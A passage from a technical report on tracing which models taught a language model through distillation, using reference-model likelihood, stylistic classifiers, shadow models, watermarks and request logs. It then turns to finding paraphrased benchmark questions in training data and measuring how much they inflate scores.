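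Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the tested model that had not yet learned from any of the candidates. Their five-step method measures how much easier each candidate's text became from the reference model to the tested model.

1. Choose proxy prompts from public data. They stand in for the real training prompts, which the investigator does not have.
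2. Have every candidate teacher answer them, and cut each answer off at 2,048 tokens so that differences in length matter less.
3. Measure the loss of each answer under the tested model (the possible student) and under the reference model.
4. Give each answer the score f = −(loss under student − loss under reference). A high score means that the answer became much easier to predict.
5. Average the scores for each candidate and rank the candidates.

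An invented example with two candidates shows why the reference matters.

| Candidate | Loss under student | Loss under reference | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The reference-based score is 0.30 for teacher A and 0.05 for teacher B, so it points to A. Later training made A's text far more predictable. Raw likelihood points to B because B's text is more predictable to the student, but that text was already predictable to the reference model, and later training hardly changed that.

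For Heron, the reference would be the company's base model before fine-tuning, and the proxy prompts could be any public questions about medicines. The company has that base model, but an outside investigator may not, and a poor substitute can ruin the test. Rawat and colleagues replaced an instruction-tuned reference with a base model in one experiment with students of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The prompts mattered much less, and students trained on mathematics answers could still be identified from answers to programming questions.

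### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

One candidate always ranks first, even if none of them taught the model. To decide whether the list includes a teacher, Rawat and colleagues use the margin between the two highest average scores. This margin should be large if the true teacher is on the list and smaller if it is missing.

The investigator then runs a significance test to check that the margin is not noise. For each prompt, they subtract the runner-up's score from the leader's, then test whether the average difference exceeds a threshold set using models with known teachers. Because the leader is the best of several candidates, they multiply the p-value by the number of candidates minus one. The same leader must also pass the test on two separate sets of prompts.

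In the example above, the margin is 0.25. Suppose there are 200 prompts and four candidates, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 0.067, which Rawat and colleagues fitted to their own students. The standard error is 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, so the margin is about 5.2 standard errors above the threshold, which is clearly significant. A margin of 0.08 would be significantly above zero but not significantly above 0.067. The threshold keeps such small margins from counting as distillation.

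Using the runner-up this way could fail when the list includes close relatives. If Osprey 1 and Osprey 2 write alike, both may score far above the other candidates but close to each other, and the test would detect no ancestor. The family usually matters more than the specific member for circular evaluation, so it would make sense to test one member at a time or compare the best candidate from each family. Rawat and colleagues' list for real models included two versions of Claude Opus, but the true teacher in those tests was always DeepSeek-R1, which had no close relative on the list.

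### How reliable the method is

Rawat and colleagues first trained their own students, so they knew each one's teacher. They fine-tuned four small models on outputs from three teachers, using two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19. Raw likelihood was right for two of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B and none of the other twelve. In a separate run with one small student, the right teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples.

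These conditions were favourable because each student had one known teacher, the teacher was on the list, and the reference was the exact model from before the distillation. When the Llama teacher wrote its answers in a specialised format, the method identified it for only two of four students. Showing the candidates a few of the student's own answers beforehand raised this to three. A developer who wanted to disguise a teacher could easily change its answer format in the same way.

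The method also identified the teacher of all seven real models tested, from a list of ten candidates. All seven had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek distilled six of them itself, and other researchers trained the seventh, s1.1-32B. The result is encouraging because the investigators did not have the training prompts. But a method biased towards R1's text would also have identified all seven correctly. The controlled experiments cannot rule out this bias, because R1 was not among their candidates.

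The result also depended on seeing R1's reasoning trace, the long working-out it writes before an answer. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. On one set of prompts, R1 wrote an average of about 5,100 words, and only 284 were the final answer, so most of what its students had learned to imitate was missing. Many commercial reasoning models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none of it, which makes them hard to test as teachers. Hidden reasoning may matter less if the student trained only on visible answers, as Heron did. Llama-3.3-70B writes no separate reasoning trace, and the method still ranked it first for all seven of its students.

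Detection, or deciding whether any candidate was the teacher, was much less accurate than ranking. Rawat and colleagues tested each of the 19 students on both prompt sets, once with its teacher on the list of candidates and once without. Guessing would be right half the time across these 76 cases.

| What the threshold had to generalise to | Correct decisions | Students whose teacher the full test detected | Students for whom it named a wrong teacher |
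|---|---|---|---|
| A new student of a familiar teacher | 82.9% | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A new teacher | 60.5% | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The size of the margin depends far more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, which both write out their reasoning, left large margins, and the full test detected them in all twelve of their students. It detected Llama-3.3-70B in only one of its seven students. A threshold that suits one kind of teacher can therefore be badly wrong for another. The threshold of 0.067 gave the correct result in 85.5% of the controlled cases but only 53.6% of those with real models. Refitting the thresholds to other students of R1 raised accuracy on the real models to 92.9%.

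An investigator who suspects a particular teacher can test for it more accurately by fine-tuning a few small models on that teacher's outputs and using them to set the threshold. The 82.9% figure is more relevant in that case. For a teacher without a calibrated threshold, 60.5% is too close to guessing to support a safety claim.

Rawat and colleagues measured false-alarm rates only on distilled students whose real teacher they had removed from the list. They did not test the margin rule on models that had never learned from another model's outputs, so its false-alarm rate for such models is unknown. They also tested only students that had one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training. Many real models have several teachers and go through further training afterwards. If one model writes the data and another rewrites it, as Qwen did with code for Olmo 3, the researchers do not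 know which of the two their method would name.

### Three disputed lineages

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three releases whose teachers, if any, are not public.

| Tested model | Reference model | Candidates at or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | OpenAI's o1, QwQ-32B-Preview |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview |

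The QwQ result is the most convincing. The reference is a close relative, and the dates fit, since R1 came out in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. But longer reasoning could also explain the result. The researchers left QwQ-32B-Preview off the candidate list because it was too close to the tested model, which left R1 as the candidate with by far the longest reasoning traces. If Alibaba had trained QwQ-32B to reason at greater length by some other means, R1's text might have become easier to predict anyway.

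The other two results are weaker. DeepSeek-MoE-16B is older and much smaller than R1. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and differs so much from GPT-OSS that Rawat and colleagues consider it an unreliable reference. They included it mainly to show what happens when no good reference is available.

The researchers used a second test, specific to o1 and its successor o3, which use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. They wrote out each o1 answer twice, once unchanged and once with these characters replaced by codes. Relative to the reference model, a student of o1 should predict the coded version less well than the original. In four students they had trained on o1's outputs, the gap was between 0.057 and 0.073. In nine comparison models, it was at most 0.037. It was 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1 and between 0.32 and 0.83 for the GPT-OSS models, depending on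 the reference.

These gaps are four to thirteen times as large as the largest gap in any known student of o1. Heavier exposure to o1 could explain this, but other factors may contribute, such as the distance between the models and their references. Rawat and colleagues treat the test as a cue, not as standalone evidence.

One of the six authors works at OpenAI, and OpenAI helped fund the work with a gift. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so a result that links R1 to o1 supports its side of the dispute. But the paper also raises awkward questions about OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and the code is public, so others can repeat the tests. Rawat and colleagues stress that all three results are preliminary. The results justify a link marked "possible" in a lineage graph, which is enough reason not to assume that QwQ would be an independent judge of a model trained on R1's outputs.

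### Clues in wording and sentences

The reference-based method needs token probabilities from the tested model. An investigator who can see only the model's answers has to rely on how they are written. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on outputs from five possible teachers and tried several ways to identify the right one. Directly comparing student and teacher text was almost useless, and so was measuring how predictable the student's text was under each teacher. The second result fits with the failure of raw likelihood in Rawat and colleagues' experiments.

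Sentence structure worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues reduced each text to sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and trained a simple classifier to identify the teacher from them. Across seven datasets, the classifier was correct for 51% to 71% of student outputs, compared with 20% for guessing. (These figures come from the paper's table, and some in the running text differ by up to eight points.) On general instructions, word sequences did about as well as part-of-speech sequences, at 56% against 55%.

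This method takes little compute, and combining many outputs from one model should make the identification of its teacher more reliable. But the classifier always chooses one of the five teachers, so it will name the wrong one if the real teacher is not among them. It is also uncertain how well a result from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, applies to current models.

Fixed phrases can give a quicker hint. Rawat and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B used numbered step headings in all 200 of its mathematics answers, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. A student model with either habit deserves a closer look. Since a prompt can easily remove such habits and a model can easily pick them up from web text, they can suggest a possible ancestor but not confirm it.

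Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, trace ancestry one sentence at a time. They take an answer from a distilled model and measure how probable each sentence is under that model, under the student before distillation, and under the teacher. If a sentence is much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, they attribute it to the teacher. If it is about equally probable under those two but more probable under the distilled model, they conclude that distillation strengthened a tendency the student already had.

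In three open models, these two types made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Sentences attributed to the teacher were most common early in an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its next steps.

The investigator must first know or guess the teacher. A high score does not prove the guess, because a different model might assign the same sentences an equally high probability. One of the three models had learned from several teachers, and Liu and colleagues tried each in turn. The method is more useful once other evidence has established the teacher. An evaluator could then use it to see whether Heron's claim that a herbal remedy is safe probably came from Osprey 1 or was already present in the base model.

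### Comparing a suspect with purpose-built models

A court or regulator might want a known false-alarm rate, which none of the teacher tests described so far provides. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short preliminary study, estimate one by training shadow models, which serve as examples of models with and without distillation. They trained 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on a Qwen model's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers, with no access to the teacher. Each copy saw a random half of 500 questions.

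The investigator measures how well the suspect and each shadow model predict the teacher's reasoning. For each question, the investigator calculates whether the suspect's result is more like those of the distilled group or the independent group, then adds up this evidence across all questions. The p-value comes from the number of independent shadow models that look at least as distilled as the suspect. With 50 independent shadow models, it cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02.

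The totals separated the two groups perfectly, although single questions barely did. The test detected every distilled suspect at the 0.02 level and flagged no independent ones. It also detected suspects trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, though less clearly and with only 20 shadow models in each group.

The experiment covers one main pairing of teacher and student, and the method's requirements are hard to meet in practice. The investigator needs questions that the suspect trained on, which Chen and Du assume the teacher's owner can find in its request logs. The shadow models also have to resemble the suspect in their starting point and training, and training a hundred copies of a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

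The comparison group is also too narrow, because the independent shadow models learned only from reference answers and never from another model's reasoning. A suspect model that learned from a different reasoning model might therefore look more like the distilled group than the independent one, and the test could identify the wrong teacher. The p-value accounts only for the alternatives that the shadow models represent, so for a model like Heron, the comparison group should include copies trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

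### Watermarks and request logs

The owner of a teacher model can look for evidence that outsiders lack by watermarking the model's outputs, for instance by making the model slightly prefer certain words according to a secret rule. A student that trains on enough of this text may acquire the same preference, which the owner can then test for. Rawat and colleagues point out that the owner must have added the watermark before anyone collected the outputs, and that later work showed training can often weaken or remove it. A surviving watermark would therefore be strong evidence of a teacher, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it.

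Request logs record who asked a model for what. In February 2026, two American companies used their logs to accuse Chinese competitors. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on 12 February that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models by "new, obfuscated methods", according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The News reported that OpenAI described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees that reached its models through third-party routers. Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation automatically.

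Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with more detail. The company counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics |
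| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical indicators, in some cases with supporting evidence from other companies. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

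Logs can reveal links that tests on the finished model would probably miss. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. A grader adds no text to the training data, and Rawat and colleagues tested their method only on students trained on a teacher's text.

But a log shows only that somebody requested the outputs, not whether a laboratory trained a model on them, or which model. Even DeepSeek's total, the smallest of the three, would be more than enough to influence a model if DeepSeek trained on it, because fine-tuning can need very few examples. Outsiders also cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic published totals and a description of its methods but not the logs.

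### Public accusations as evidence of lineage

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic's own list has seven laboratories (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

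Others dispute these claims. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials made similar allegations about Moonshot's model Kimi K3 in July. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* by Chen and Zhang (2026). Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless in September and said distillation is a common and neutral practice that US companies use too.

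To trace lineage, an evaluator only needs to know whether the distillation happened, though much of this argument is about whether it was legitimate. The accusers have the best evidence on whether it happened, but they also have commercial and political reasons to make the accusation. A reasonable approach is to enter the link in the lineage graph as alleged, with the name of the accuser, and to avoid a judge from the accuser's model family where another is available. These precautions do little harm if the accusation turns out to be false.

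The entry should also include dates, because they limit which models an accusation can affect. The alleged Alibaba campaign ran from April to June 2026. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models used to build Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super came out earlier, so the campaign cannot have influenced them. Qwen models released after the campaign could have been influenced, as could any student models trained on their outputs.

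### What a negative result means

A test may find no undisclosed ancestor because it is too weak to detect one. The best safeguard is to run the same test on a model known to have learned from the suspected teacher, ideally one similar in size and training to the tested model. If the test misses the teacher there, a negative result for the tested model is uninformative. Heron's evaluators would fine-tune a comparable model on a few thousand Osprey 1 answers and check that the test detects Osprey 1.

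A negative result should also name the candidate teachers tested, as in "We found no sign of training on outputs from Osprey 1, with a test that detected it in four of five known students." None of these methods can support the broader claim "we found no undisclosed teachers." A clean request log doesn't rule out training on a model's outputs, because a developer can get them from a public dataset, such as GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, without contacting the company that runs the model.

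| Method | Access it needs | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | Next tokens from the tested model, the suspected parent and unrelated controls | No unusual agreement with this parent. Heavy later training could hide a link, and a teacher would not show up |
| Stemma | Answer probabilities from the suspected parent, text from the tested model | The tested model does not repeat this parent's unusual choices. It may still have learned from the parent's outputs |
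| Reference-based detection | Token probabilities from the tested model and an earlier version, text from each candidate with its reasoning | No candidate stood out. The teacher may be missing from the list, hide its reasoning, leave a faint signal or have a close relative on the list |
| Classifier of wording and syntax | Text from the tested model and each candidate | The classifier always names a candidate, so it cannot show that there was no teacher |
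| Sentence-level tracing | Token probabilities from the tested model, its original version and a suspected teacher | Few sentences point to this teacher. Others remain possible |
| Shadow models | Questions the suspect trained on, the teacher's reasoning, token probabilities or text from the suspect, and the means to train many comparable models | The suspect resembles models that never saw this teacher's reasoning, provided that its training was similar to theirs |
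| Watermark | The owner's secret rule, and a watermark already in place when somebody collected the outputs | The model did not learn from marked text, or training weakened the mark |
| Request logs | The provider's internal records | The provider did not recognise a campaign. The outputs may have come through a proxy service or a public dataset |

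## Searching training data for rewritten test questions

A teacher model that saw a benchmark during pre-training can pass reworded questions on to its students, as Osprey 1 did when it turned the ibuprofen question into one about naproxen. Once the lineage graph shows which models wrote the training data, the investigator can search that data for test questions. The search starts with string matching, which finds copies, and embedding search, which finds items with a similar meaning, because both take little compute. A model or a person then decides which of those items are equivalent to a test question, and a controlled training run measures how much they raise the score.

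### Exact and n-gram matching

Most developers use n-gram filters, which flag text that shares n consecutive words with a test question, where n is usually 8 to 13. These filters are fast enough to run on trillions of words, and they catch copies with small edits at the beginning or end.

N-gram filters don't catch paraphrases. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the school maths benchmark GSM8K, in which "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" is rewritten as "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The two problems go on to describe the same breakfast, muffins and price per egg, so they have the same answer. But they never share more than four words in a row, as in "muffins for her friends", so a 10-gram filter finds no match. A 4-gram filter would catch the pair, but it would also flag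 an enormous amount of unrelated text. Even long matches can be false alarms, because two different multiple-choice questions may have the same list of options.

Developers still depend on this check. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on six open models, describes an 8-gram filter applied to all the training data and acknowledges that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. This gap is large because about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic.

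Exact copies can also survive if the filter does not cover every training stage. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 explains that it focused its filtering on midtraining because earlier work suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Spiesberger and colleagues later found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Ai2 has since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this. Reinforcement learning can also improve general reasoning, so only a run without the copies could settle the question.

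### Embedding search

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The investigator embeds every training and test item, then lists the closest training items for each test item.

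No single similarity threshold works well for deciding which items to delete. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited questions on abstract algebra but missed rewritten sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, almost no pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60–85% were.

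Yang and colleagues compared the checks on 200 pairs of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Half matched a question with its rewritten version, and half were random. The table shows the range of F1 scores across three subjects. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A check gets a high F1 only if it finds most duplicates and raises few false alarms.

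| Check | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram matching | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search, standard model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embedding search, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search, then a model as judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

A real training set is a harder test than this, because true duplicates are a tiny fraction of it and the other candidates are often close in topic. The comparison still supports using embeddings to shortlist candidates and a more accurate method to decide which are duplicates.

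The model judge can miss rewritten questions if the shortlist leaves them out. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes the full sequence, from exact and 8-gram matching to embedding search and a model judge, in which only candidates with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 are kept. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates well below 0.75. They used a different embedding model, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a developer should check a sample from below the cut-off before trusting it.

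### Deciding whether a pair is equivalent

Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, a semantic duplicate must show how to solve the test item, but the test item need not show how to solve the duplicate. For example, one test problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to check whether two lists share an element. A training item about finding all the shared elements counts as a duplicate, because anyone who can find them can also tell whether there are any. A training item that solves only part of a test problem does not count.

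This definition is broad. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 duplicate pairs by type. The most common type was a different problem with the same underlying algorithm, which made up 63.2% of the pairs for CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming problems, and 42.9% for MBPP. Pairs that restate the same task, whether nearly word for word, reworded or translated into another language, made up 27.1% for CodeForces and 30.4% for MBPP. A sceptic could reasonably call some of the other pairs ordinary programming education. An investigator should report the types separately so a reader with a narrower definition can recalculate the result.

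A model has to judge most of the pairs because there are too many for people to read. Spiesberger and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and compared it with human labels on 190 items. It accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and 16.5% of such MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked every pair that Flash had flagged.

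The 5.5% figure understates the effect of those false alarms, because the headline result counts problems with at least one duplicate. If a judge checks 100 unrelated candidates per problem and has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each one as a duplicate, it will find a false duplicate for 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the problems. A person should therefore check the problems that have only one or two matches.

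### The duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of the post-training data for its Instruct version, about 260 GB in total. Embedding this data took about two days on eight high-end GPUs. For each test problem, the judge examined 100 close matches from each of five datasets.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is unlikely to come from false alarms, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates. A more cautious figure for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate, because checking only one match per problem gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. But the search didn't cover most of the pre-training data, so the true share could also be higher than 75.9%. The search found no duplicates of MuSR,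 a benchmark of long murder mysteries that take reasoning to solve.

The researchers then reproduced several developers' published filters and ran them on the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full pipeline) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
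| Claude Opus 4.5 (full pipeline) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The removal rates would probably be higher on raw data, because Ai2 had already filtered part of this corpus and may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to find. But the table shows what remains in a training set after a developer has followed normal practice. Spiesberger and colleagues looked up the filters used for nine model releases, and only Gemini 2.5's report mentions a check based on meaning, without naming the method.

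Some developers now do more. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of post-training data against 30 benchmarks, in which a model judge verified each shortlisted pair. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. NVIDIA points out that contamination can also produce a worse model, because developers use the same benchmarks to choose between saved versions during training. The 6.0% is far below the figures for Olmo 3, but the benchmarks, the data and probably the definition of a match all differ, so the comparison does not show that NVIDIA's data was cleaner.

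### Training on half of a benchmark

Finding duplicates does not show how much they changed the score. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded GSM8K test questions, and its score rose from 28.7 to 95.3. This was an extreme case, because the training set was made from the test itself. They also found that CodeAlpaca, an existing dataset generated by an OpenAI model, contained rewritten versions of 21 of the 164 problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval.

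Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. A gain only on the seen half would suggest the model had learned those particular items, while a gain on both would mean it had learned something about the benchmark as a whole. To find out how far that learning extended, they also tested the model on a control benchmark from a similar field.

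The table gives accuracy in percent. Before fine-tuning, it was 66.0 on MuSR and 46.4 on MBPP.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | n/a | 65.3–68.6 | n/a | 48.8 |

Training on duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries improved scores just as much on the other half. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because scores improved on new items from the same benchmark but not on the control. An investigator who deletes the contaminated questions and rescores the model on the rest may therefore still get an inflated score.

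The effect was not universal. Exact copies raised accuracy on both halves of ZebraLogic, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy from 36.9% to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on many of these puzzles.

All three control benchmarks have weaknesses. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing. A model that scores near chance on a test may not show an improvement even if its reasoning has improved. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval was a closer match for MBPP, but the model's HumanEval score also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model seems to have learned some Python from the MBPP duplicates that was useful elsewhere, so it is hard to describe what it learned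 as shallow.

The near-neighbour control, in the last row of the table, tests whether similar subject matter is enough to produce the gain. It used the non-duplicate corpus items closest to the benchmark in embedding space, and these hardly helped. For MBPP, this is good evidence that similar subject matter is not enough, because the corpus is full of similar exercises. The evidence is weaker for MuSR, because nothing in the corpus resembled a MuSR mystery (the highest similarity was only about 0.4). Mysteries with new plots would have been a better control.

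Olmo 3 Instruct does not normally write out long reasoning, so Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions to the duplicates for the fine-tuning data. Part of the gain may therefore come from distillation. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead, accuracy on MuSR was 4.2 to 4.8 points lower. Most of the gain remained, but a model can still learn a good deal about solving mysteries from a weaker model's solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues describe these solutions only for the duplicates. If the near neighbours kept their original answers, the two groups differed in the source of their answers as well as in their questions.

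### Training at a realistic rate

Few developers would fine-tune a model on nothing but test duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a proportion of duplicates based on what they had found. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of training items closest to a given test problem were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 training items.

They applied this rate to MuSR, which was convenient because Olmo 3's post-training data contained no duplicates of it. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary examples. In the contaminated set, they replaced 500 of these with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The other 125 mysteries remained unseen. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

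| Model | Clean training | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the Olmo result is the weakest (p = 0.037). After five passes, the clean Olmo model was slightly ahead on unseen items, at 57.4% against 56.5%. It then got worse while the contaminated one improved, and its decline accounts for more than half of the final gap. The Qwen results are more convincing because both contaminated models were already significantly ahead after five passes.

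The duplication rate per test item is realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, because simple Python exercises are much more common on the web than murder mysteries with a fixed logical structure. Every seen item had four duplicates, so 5% of the training set were MuSR-style mysteries. The experiment shows that a plausible amount of contamination can raise a score by about ten points, but an investigator would need a separate estimate for any other benchmark.

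### Gains from same-lineage text

A model's score can also rise after it trains on synthetic text unrelated to the test. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 5 million tokens of text that models had written without a prompt. Text that Qwen2.5-0.5B had written itself helped most, with gains in reasoning, mathematics and code. Text from Qwen2.5-7B came second. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often did harm. An equal amount of ordinary text did not reproduce the gains in mathematics and code.

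The researchers suggest that compatible text brings out abilities that the model already has. To test whether contamination explained the gains, they split the synthetic text at a similarity of 0.35 to GSM8K questions and trained a separate model on each part. The two models improved almost identically. The part below 0.35 was very unlikely to contain a duplicate, so the gain did not require duplicates.

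This is a serious alternative explanation for any student model trained on a related model's outputs. An investigator might find a few semantic duplicates in the training data, see that the score rose after training, and attribute the gain to the duplicates when the rest of the text produced it.

The study does not show that duplicates are harmless, though. Alemohammad and colleagues did not establish that the part above 0.35 contained any, and in Spiesberger and colleagues' search most items just above that level were unrelated to the test. The gains also depended on the model, as Llama-3.2-1B did not improve at mathematics or code under the same procedure. Qwen's pre-training data is closed, so the abilities that resurfaced could partly reflect earlier exposure to the benchmarks. In separate experiments on Pythia, an older family of open models, self-training greatly reduced word-for-word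 recall of training text while some benchmark scores rose. This makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out earlier exposure in Qwen.

To separate contamination from these gains, the investigator has to use the same generator throughout. Suppose Heron's developer trains three copies of its base model on the same Osprey 1 answers, except for a few hundred items that differ between copies. Osprey 1 also writes those items, in the same length and format.

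| Copy | Items that differ |
|---|---|
| A | Ordinary questions about medicines |
| B | New questions of the same kind as the benchmark's, none of which duplicates a test item |
| C | Confirmed semantic duplicates of half the benchmark |

Any improvement of copy A over the base model comes from Osprey 1's text in general. The difference between A and B is the effect of practising this kind of question, and the difference between B and C is the effect of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues' realistic-rate experiment compares something like A and C, without B. GPT-4 also wrote the duplicate mysteries, while the examples they replaced came from Olmo 3's usual data. The ten-point gain may therefore include some benefit from practising mysteries or from GPT-4's text.

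### When the training data is closed

An outsider who cannot search the training data can reword the test questions and see whether the score falls. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models fell on reworded school science questions. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording can raise performance as well as lower it, so a fall may only reflect sensitivity to wording. A steady score does not rule out contamination either, because a model trained on semantic duplicates has already learned from reworded questions and should do well on another rewording.

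Statistical detectors look for signs that test items are unusually familiar to a model, such as a low loss. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method needs comparison questions that closely match the test but are new to the model, and it gave false positives without them. Another generates its own comparison questions, but a typical benchmark was too small for this to work. The third, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other items from the benchmark lowers its confidence, which can happen if it has already learned them. CoDeC often gave the same result for the part of a dataset that a model had trained on and the part it hadn't.

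A detector can also find nothing because the test has too few questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest exposed share of a benchmark that an audit can reliably find:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

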